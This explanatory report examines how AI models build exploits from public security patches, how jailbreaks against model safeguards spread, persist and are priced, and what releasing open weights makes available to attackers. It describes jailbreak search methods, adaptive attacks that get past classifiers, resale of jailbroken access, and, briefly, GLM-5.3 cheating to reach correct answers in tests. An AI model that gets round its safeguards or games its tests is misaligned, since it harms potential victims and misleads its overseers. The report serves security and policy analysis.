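| Firefox flaws reproduced, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws reproduced, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Full Windows privilege escalations | 0 | 8 |

The two models differed much less in causing crashes than in building exploits, which fits earlier experience that turning a crash into control of the program is often the hardest step. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. When the researchers ran 50 more attempts to trigger a crash with each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 did so on one. Reliability matters most to unskilled users, because they cannot fix an attempt that nearly works.

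The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, less than the average of about $3,000 for a standalone exploit on RuMarket. The figures cover different exploits and years, but they show that an attacker might now save little by waiting for someone to publish an exploit. In the earlier invented example, cutting the development cost from $50,000 to $2,000 would let the less skilled group make $16,000, even if nobody released any exploit code.

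Microsoft's advisories had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a privilege escalation for one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft will have to recalibrate the ratings, which reflect what human researchers can do. A crash alone doesn't prove a rating wrong, but an administrator who postpones patches for low-rated flaws is taking a greater risk than before.

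### What the tests left out

The Firefox exploits would not have broken into a normal copy of Firefox. The models attacked SpiderMonkey running by itself. The full browser also has a sandbox, which limits what a web page's code can reach even after an attacker has taken it over. Anthropic acknowledged that Firefox's layers of defence would have stopped earlier exploits Claude had written. Attackers do sometimes escape the sandbox, but Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that they must combine the escape with another exploit to compromise the whole browser. The Windows exploits were also only part of an attack, because they worked only for someone who could already run a program on the machine.

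The researchers gave the models a lot of help. In the Windows test, they supplied a reconstruction of the program's code, a list of the functions the patch had changed, and a test machine running the exact vulnerable version. They set that machine to crash as soon as a memory error occurred and wrote scripts that ran each attempt and reported the result. In the Firefox test, the models received only changes already identified as security fixes, whereas an attacker has to pick such fixes out from ordinary changes.

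Other conditions made the work harder than it might be for an attacker. Xiao and colleagues withheld Mozilla's advisories and removed the test that Mozilla's programmers had written for each repaired flaw. Such a test can show how to trigger the flaw. An attacker with internet access might find some of this material, or someone else's analysis of the flaw.

Xiao and colleagues also switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's models, which an ordinary customer would have needed a jailbreak to get past. The models didn't have to find targets, reach victims or avoid defenders, tasks that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge take time and resources in a real campaign. The experiment covers only one of the six steps of an attack, building the exploit, since the patch had already revealed the flaw.

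### Did the exploits need no expertise?

In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of 21 Windows flaws taken from two months of patches, at a cost of $15,700. These results are more modest than their conclusion that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in one afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and "with no specialized expertise".

The claim about expertise is also too strong. Eight researchers at a leading AI company designed the test, and they reused software from earlier work with Mozilla for the Firefox part. No novice took part. A novice would have had to obtain a model without safeguards, set up the vulnerable system, prepare the files and recognise whether the result was genuine. The researchers had an automatic grader to check this; it reran the Windows exploits on a clean machine and looked for cheating.

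The experiment does support the narrower claim that Mythos Preview needed no expert for each new exploit once the set-up existed. This could matter almost as much, because an expert used to have to work on every exploit, whereas someone can build a test set-up once and share it, much as the makers of Metasploit share their toolkit. A novice might also have an AI agent build the set-up. Claude Code's success in the study by Sperisen and colleagues makes this plausible, but preparing a Windows kernel for this kind of analysis is a different task, and Xiao and colleagues did not test whether an agent could do it.

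### Epoch AI's attack on the complete browser

A study that the research organisation Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026 removed several of these limits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe testing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. They and their colleagues had it attack the whole Firefox browser, including its sandbox.

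Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it releases the version that contains them. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, explains that Mozilla describes the fixes as ordinary improvements so that they don't stand out. A flaw at this stage counts as an N-day because the fix is public, but users have no update to install, so they are as defenceless as they would be against a zero-day.

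The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and gave it no further help. The model identified which changes fixed security flaws, chose which flaws to exploit and built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. In a real attack, the file could contain saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website.

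The method worked against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt had up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

For the most recent Firefox versions, the published fixes were not enough to build a working exploit. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 worked out from a fix how to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's protections still kept it from the file. It got past them with another, unpublished flaw, and KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered this flaw by itself in every attempt. A model that could read patches but not find new flaws would therefore have failed. Mozilla repaired the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it. They expect the repair to make similar attacks harder.

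The expert help went into the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in fees for running models against Firefox, including fees for building a realistic offline copy of the attacker's environment and for preliminary testing, but not counting their own working time. That is about $17,000 for each of six versions. If the same set-up kept working through a year of weekly releases, the average would fall to about $3,000. An attacker might also spend less on preparation, because attacking the current version doesn't require hiding later information from the model.

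The researchers meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. On RAND's scale, a $1,000 attack that takes two days fits the lowest level, OC1, but a $100,000 budget fits OC3. The study shows that someone at OC1 could probably run the finished system, but it doesn't show that they could have built it.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did not stop Epoch AI's researchers, who presented the task as a security exercise. None of the companies through which they ran the model, including Z.ai, blocked the task. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with their finding.

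The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence of Chrome's safety, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Closed models have gone further. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) reports that one built five complete exploit chains in laboratory tests, each combining several flaws. In November, OpenAI reported 948 privilege-escalation exploits for Linux, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that downloadable models trail closed ones by six to seven months.

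### Hours to build, days to patch

In both experiments, the models finished long before most users would have had the fix.

| Software | Time to build exploits | Time for the fix to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| SpiderMonkey (Mythos Preview) | Under one hour for the first, about 12 hours for all eight | Median of 19 days from public fix to release |
| Windows kernel (Mythos Preview) | At most 5.7 hours | Seven days to reach 90% of devices under Windows Autopatch, with a forced restart on day 11 |
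| Complete Firefox (GLM-5.3) | 12 to 48 hours | About a week between releases |

Firefox and Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organisation's computers, are both fast by industry standards. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders, as it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates between major versions. The faster schedule did not stop GLM-5.3, whose six targets came out within 40 days. Even if Mozilla shipped every fix in the next weekly release, a fix published at the start of the week could give attackers five days with an exploit that took 48 hours to build.

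Software makers can shorten part of this delay themselves. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine. But keeping a fix private may not be enough if a model can find the flaw without it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch came out, when he had only heard a rumour of roughly what it was about.

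Withholding exploit code still has some value where models fail to build their own. Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. PHP2Shell provides a useful check on these experiments. GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months when the PHP patches came out, but soon after their release VulnCheck still knew of no public exploit that could get past ASLR. Some attackers may have built one in private, or few may have tried with a suitable model. But if any novice with a downloaded model could have rebuilt the exploit in two days, the millions of recorded attempts would probably have produced many more victims. Trail of Bits was therefore probably right to keep its exploit unpublished.

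But criminals have started to automate the same work. In November, Google described an AI program that analyses patches and writes exploits, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026). Google found the program on an attacker's server, according to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026).

### Which systems are left most exposed?

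Faster exploits and cheaper exploits endanger different systems. The table compares RAND's older median of 22 days to develop an exploit with Mythos Preview's maximum of six hours for Windows. It assumes that work on the exploit starts the day the fix becomes public.

| Owner installs the patch after | Days exposed if the exploit takes 22 days | Days exposed if it takes six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 6¾ |
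| 30 days | 8 | 29¾ |
| 365 days | 343 | 364¾ |

Faster exploit development matters most to organisations that patch within days or weeks. They used to finish before a typical exploit was ready, but now they may be open to attack for almost all of that time. They often can't patch much faster, because they have to check that an update won't crash their systems and may have to shut those systems down to install it, as Axios notes. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who has questioned the common deadlines of seven or 30 days because AI has made it easier to turn a patch into an exploit.

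Faster exploit development changes little for a system that goes unpatched for a year, because it was already exposed for most of that time. Cheaper development can matter more, because many slow-to-patch products are too uncommon to repay weeks of an expert's work. With the invented values used earlier, a group that spends $50,000 on an exploit needs more than 52,000 open systems to make a profit, but at $2,000 it needs only a little over 4,000. Products that attackers used to ignore could then become worthwhile targets.

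Xiao and colleagues expect the greatest danger for industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, whose owners may have to wait for scheduled maintenance, keep the equipment running without a break, or depend on the manufacturer for new firmware, the software built into a device. Ament and colleagues worry most about router firmware and phone operating systems, whose updates often take weeks or months to reach users, according to KIberblick. Neither group attacked such devices, and some may be harder for a model to analyse than Firefox or Windows. In June, Mythos Preview could rebuild exploits for Windows without the source code, but Epoch AI did not test whether an open-weight model could do the same. Manufacturers of these devices often keep their source code private.

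## How do published jailbreaks spread, and how long do they work?

An AI model that can turn a patch into an exploit is useful to a criminal only if it does so on request. An ordinary customer may need a jailbreak because, unlike Xiao and colleagues, they can't switch off the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

People have shared jailbreaks since chatbots became popular. For their paper *Do Anything Now*, Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective got two leading OpenAI models of the time to answer about 95% of forbidden questions, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Users only had to copy and paste them. Cells of the jihadist group Boko Haram have also trained one another in jailbreaking, according to reports discussed in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026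 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

### What a jailbreak gives its user

A jailbreak gives an attacker access to abilities the model already has, so its value depends on how much better the model is than the attacker's existing tools. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking rates severity by how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious because no other tool could find it, but it would score zero now that every scanner detects the flaw.

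A dispute in June 2026 concerned whether a jailbreak gave users abilities they could not get from other models. Researchers at Amazon had got Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating one of them. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who reviewed the report and said she was not paid for it, also thought the model was working as intended, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). The jailbreak would have given a novice almost nothing that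 an older model could not.

The user also has to be able to tell good answers from bad ones. Anthropic's scale gives a jailbreak a lower score if only an expert could pick out the outputs that work. Telling them apart used to be a serious obstacle, because jailbreaks often made the answers worse. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) notes that only two of the 38 jailbreaks researchers tested in 2024 had meaningful success while keeping answer quality reasonable.

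The loss of quality from jailbreaking has shrunk as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Anthropic models and gave them multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had plenty of time to reason. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, so a casual user would probably do worse.

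Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on the long tasks that hacking involves. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of about 40% in a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent. They suggest that small errors build up over many steps. As a hypothetical example, if a jailbreak lowered the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 90%, the chance of getting ten steps right in a row would fall from about 60% to about 35%.

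Answers about some steps of an attack are easier to judge than answers about others. A novice can run an exploit on a test machine to see whether it works, but can't easily check advice on avoiding detection in a company's network.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and that public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit as an agent and mentioned no malicious purpose.

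### How jailbreaks differ from exploit code

| | Exploit code | Jailbreak of a model on its developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it | The maker writes a patch, but each owner has to install it | The developer, for all users at once |
| How quickly | Days to years, depending on the owner | Within 18 days in the Fable 5 case |
| Whether it works elsewhere | Only where the same flaw exists, and sometimes only with similar settings | The exact wording may fail on another model, but the idea behind it often carries over |
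| Who can see its use | The victim, if anyone is watching | The developer, who can also close accounts |

Anthropic dealt with the Amazon researchers' jailbreak by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic announced the fix on 30 June, 18 days after the export controls began. By comparison, nearly 30 million servers still lacked the PHP2Shell patches two weeks after their release. Anthropic's response may have been unusually fast, because most developers will not work under such pressure from a government.

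Developers can search past conversations for signs that a jailbreak has worked. After a researcher publicised a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got truly dangerous content from it, SecurityWeek reported. The company also disputed the researcher's examples, saying some had not come from Fable 5. Outsiders cannot check such a review, but nobody could carry out a similar one for a downloaded exploit. Constant screening also now takes little extra computing power. Anthropic said one of its newer systems adds about 1%.

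Detection matters more to unskilled users because they fail more often. Even the same jailbreak can give different results. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that when researchers ran each prompt ten times, almost one prompt in five produced results ranging from complete failure to complete success. Retrying therefore makes sense. If a prompt works 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. But they will also produce about eight failures, any of which could draw attention to the account.

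### Which jailbreaks survive an update?

A fix for one jailbreak often leaves similar ones working. The nonprofit FAR.AI, which tests the safeguards of leading models, built its attacks largely from public sources but adapted most of the techniques instead of copying them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* that developers block the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying idea still works in a new form. A user who can only copy and paste therefore loses a working jailbreak sooner than one who understands why the prompt worked. Swire describes a script kiddie with the same problem, who follows instructions and is stuck when one step fails.

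Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, 0DIN, counted the jailbreaks that worked on successive Anthropic models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which was suspended before testing finished. The count fell by 30% between the first two models and by up to 88% between the last two. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that another attack, which researchers tested on leading models in May 2026, was much less effective on OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack still partly worked, even though the researchers had disclosed it and developers had updated their models.

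Well-defended models now resist some kinds of attack much better than others. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that both models almost completely resisted prompts that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most successful attacks came from programs that adjusted their prompts in response to the model's answers. Writing such a program takes skill, but its author could publish it, as others have published exploit toolkits, and it would not depend on any one prompt.

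An experiment with small models helps to explain why some jailbreaks last. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text (pretraining) and later teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares 91 jailbreak templates, reusable texts into which a user inserts a request, on pairs of models trained with different random choices at one or both stages. When the choices differed only in the later training, the template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of comparisons. When they differed in pretraining as well, this fell to 27%.

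The best template changed, but the models' weak points overlapped a great deal. The prompts that worked best against one model succeeded only about 7% less often against another pretrained separately on the same data. A single favourite jailbreak may therefore stop working when a new model comes out, but several from a collection of dozens will probably still work. These models were far smaller than commercial ones and had no classifiers. The repeated safety training used the same examples in a different order, so the experiment does not show how well a targeted fix works.

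Jailbreaks can also transfer from small models to large ones. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described finding some on small open-weight models that then worked on leading systems. An attacker can therefore do the early trial and error on a private computer, where no model developer can see it.

### What it costs to find a new jailbreak

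How hard it is to find a new jailbreak depends mostly on which model the attacker targets. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested several leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that an experienced tester put together. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field, such as hacking or biological weapons.

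| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak for help with hacking, at $24. For the two models where no universal jailbreak was found, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

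Expertise made a large difference even on the weakly defended models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 2% of the random combinations worked, compared with 46% of the expert's. But a novice with the right software hardly needs the expert, because a random search finds a universal jailbreak on either model for less than $300 on average. That average excludes the cost of building FAR.AI's software, much as Epoch AI's $1,000 per Firefox version excluded the cost of preparation.

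The best-defended models take much more work to jailbreak. The 40-fold difference in effort that AISI found between two systems concerned biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the older system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Testers in an external bug-bounty programme later spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Bansal in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*.

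Protection against biological misuse is weak evidence of protection against other misuse. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies, gives a time of five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Hacking requests are also harder to screen than requests about biological weapons, because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers.

FAR.AI's zeros also don't mean that the strongest models are safe from experts, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. These attacks cost more to run but can work better against strong defences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced an automated attack of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. When Zhu and colleagues used it on three Anthropic models older than Fable 5, 92% to 100% of harmful biology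 requests got past the classifier. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its normal performance, so a skilled attacker could use nearly all of the model's capability.

### Paying someone else to do it

Someone who finds a good jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret, because publishing it shows the developer what to fix. They can sell access to a jailbroken model without revealing the jailbreak, and replace the jailbreak when it stops working. The buyer only has to type requests but, as with the exploit kits on RuMarket, depends on someone to keep the service running.

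In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported that criminals were selling access to chatbots through the messaging app Telegram. The chatbots were called WormGPT, after a criminal chatbot from 2023. Two of them ran on existing models, Grok and the open-weight Mixtral, with added instructions to override the safeguards, so the sellers did not need to train their own models.

Other sellers use stolen accounts. In 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers using stolen cloud logins to run AI models, which could cost the account's owner more than $46,000 a day. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, accusing it of breaking into customers' AI accounts, changing what the services would produce and reselling access with instructions for making harmful content. That content included fake intimate images of celebrities, so the case is better evidence of a trade in access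 than of novices buying expert hacking skills.

Stolen accounts also make it harder for a developer to ban users. Closing a stolen account cuts off the legitimate customer, while the seller can move its buyers to another one. The developer may still recognise the jailbreak and block it on every account at once, so a seller needs a supply of both stolen accounts and working jailbreaks.

### How far do jailbreaks equalise attackers?

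On a weakly defended model, a published jailbreak can give a novice and an expert almost the same access. The expert will still choose better tasks and notice more mistakes, though this advantage shrinks when the model can test its own work, as it can with many exploits. Public jailbreaks currently mostly fail on the best-defended models, which favours people who have the skill, time or money to develop new ones.

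How long attackers keep this access depends more on the least protected model that can do the job than on any one jailbreak, because, as Timm and colleagues point out, an attacker who loses access to one model can try the next. New versions of a model do not always remove its jailbreaks either. In their tests, Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal jailbreaks for biology found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in the other four fields, including hacking. A single jailbreak may therefore give novices little lasting help if the company blocks it within weeks, but a family of similar jailbreaks can keep a comparable model available to them for months.

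## What does releasing a model's weights make available to everyone?

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can no longer block jailbreaks, monitor use or recall copies. The model also stays useful to attackers after system owners patch any one flaw, because attackers can use it to exploit the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new flaw leaves 1,000 systems open to attack and that owners patch 90% of them within six months. After six months, an attacker with a published exploit for one flaw would have about 100 targets left, while an attacker whose model could exploit a new flaw every 30 days would have about 2,900.

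Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers that screen requests and answers. AISI notes that they can often easily reverse the refusal training too. CAISI changed only the prompts when it measured how often GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests, so it described its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

Many users would not need to remove the model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, so the wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference between SaferAI's and CAISI's results.

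Criminals noticed GLM-5.2 within days of its release in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes discussions of it on Russian-language forums. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers could now build their own versions of the malicious chatbots, jailbreaks and stolen account keys they used to buy from other criminals.

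### How far behind are downloadable models?

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and a downloadable model matching it. For defenders, it is a period in which to prepare. AISI measured the lag for hacking in July 2026 with two tests:

- **Short tasks.** There were 70, covering skills such as finding flaws, exploiting them and breaking encryption. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical non-expert, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task.
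- **A simulated attack on a company network.** It had 32 steps and involved about 20 computers. The models began with access to the network and had to plan and carry out the rest themselves. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

The open models were GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AISI compared them with older closed models, mostly from Anthropic.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
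|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, four months older | Level with Opus 4.5, five months older |
| Network attack | Level with Opus 4.5, almost seven months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |
| Price of one attempt at the network attack | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to sustain such a long plan.

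The open models were much cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, enough for 71 attempts with V4-Pro. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Extra attempts help when success is partly luck, but not when a model gets stuck at the same step every time.

CAISI's July assessment also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. But a four-month lag can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI gave models 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, along with the patch for each, and scored how far they got towards a complete exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the public models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 38% and 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. CAISI switched off the closed models' screening systems for this test. An attacker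 who already had a good jailbreak for Opus 4.8 would therefore have gained little skill from GLM-5.2, but would have gained privacy and access that nobody could withdraw.

The lag in general ability has been shorter. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at three months on average, using an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged four months since January. The general lag seems to have grown slightly while AISI's figure for hacking shrank, although the two organisations use different tests and methods.

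Public tests may make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble a public test, or the test questions themselves can end up in the training data. Either raises the model's score more than its ability. If makers of open models do this more than their rivals, the true lag is longer than it looks. CAISI's results fit this argument. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 61%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on the private test. However, the gap may be wider on the private test because that test is harder. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special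 effort to get the best out of them.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two stronger open models have appeared since those assessments. Z.ai released the weights of one, GLM-5.3, in late August, after a two-week delay for safety work. In October, Barry estimated a six-to-seven-month lag for this model. That leaves unclear whether GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, because the lag could be counted back from the release of the weights, to as early as January, or from the date of the estimate, to as late as mid-April. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, consider the two models comparable in that both can build complete exploits on their own.

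The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. The model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, and neither could complete AISI's hardest network. In July, AISI had cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of June's best closed models about five months later, and AISI concluded that the lag between open and closed models had broadly held.

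The lag also changes from day to day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag in general ability from the first public closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had replaced it. Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from a US company, was 177 days behind on the same date.

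None of these figures predicts how long an open model will take to match today's best closed one. They also start from a closed model's release, so they leave out any time the developer spent using it privately.

### Can a developer leave out the dangerous skills?

Since users can remove refusals, a developer might try to stop the model from learning harmful skills. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

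The new model gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor, and would have gained 57.5 if the material had not been removed. Removing it cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. The effect could be larger in a long attack, because the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack consisted of ten such tasks and allowed no second attempts, the chance of completing it would fall from about 37% to 12%. But attackers can often try again, and AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well as Mythos 5 on long attacks.

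Removing documents about attacks from a model's training data has a limited effect because much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can understand an unfamiliar program, find its mistakes and test a repair already has most of the skills needed to exploit those mistakes. Developers can also add hacking skill after the initial training on text. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributed all the improvement to later training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

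Users can restore some of the missing knowledge by including a document about an attack technique in the prompt, letting the model search the web, or training it further on attack material. Further training takes skill, but one person can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else.

Moonshot's figures come from a single test, so they don't show how well removal works in general. Removal may be more effective for skills that depend on specific facts a model can't easily infer, which may include some biological weapons work.

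### What a downloader still needs

Few attackers own a computer that could run these models. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each have about 700 billion weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes even in the compressed form CAISI used, with one byte per weight. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, including H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. It would take at least five H200s to hold the model. If a chip rented for $3 an hour, eight of them would cost about $1,150 for 48 hours. Even the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

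Paying a company that already runs the model is easier than running it oneself, and Ament and colleagues did this in their Firefox study. Such a company could monitor its customers, but none of the companies they used blocked the work. An attacker who takes the easier route gives up guaranteed privacy, but at present may not lose much by doing so.

The model also needs agent software to carry out its commands and return the results, which the model uses to choose its next step. Anyone can get general-purpose agent software for free, but adapting it to a difficult target can cost far more than running the model, as Epoch AI's $100,000 of preparation and testing showed. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Fortune that open models can be harder to set up than closed ones but cost less (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing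 wave of cyber attacks*).

Users also need the judgement to notice when the model has gone wrong. The AI security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in multistage attacks but violated its instructions in separate tests. The model cheated to reach correct answers, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A novice might not realise that a shortcut that worked in a test would fail against a real target. In June, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many AI-generated exploits used in real attacks were not very good, and that attackers' skill with AI had not caught up with their ambitions. Baker spoke before the release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which need less supervision.

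These requirements will probably matter less as people share their work. A skilled user can publish a model with its refusals removed, together with agent software and instructions. The next user mainly needs money for computing and enough knowledge to choose a target and use the access gained.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that the consequences could be "severe" if abilities like the model's spread to people who would misuse them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin went further, saying it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.

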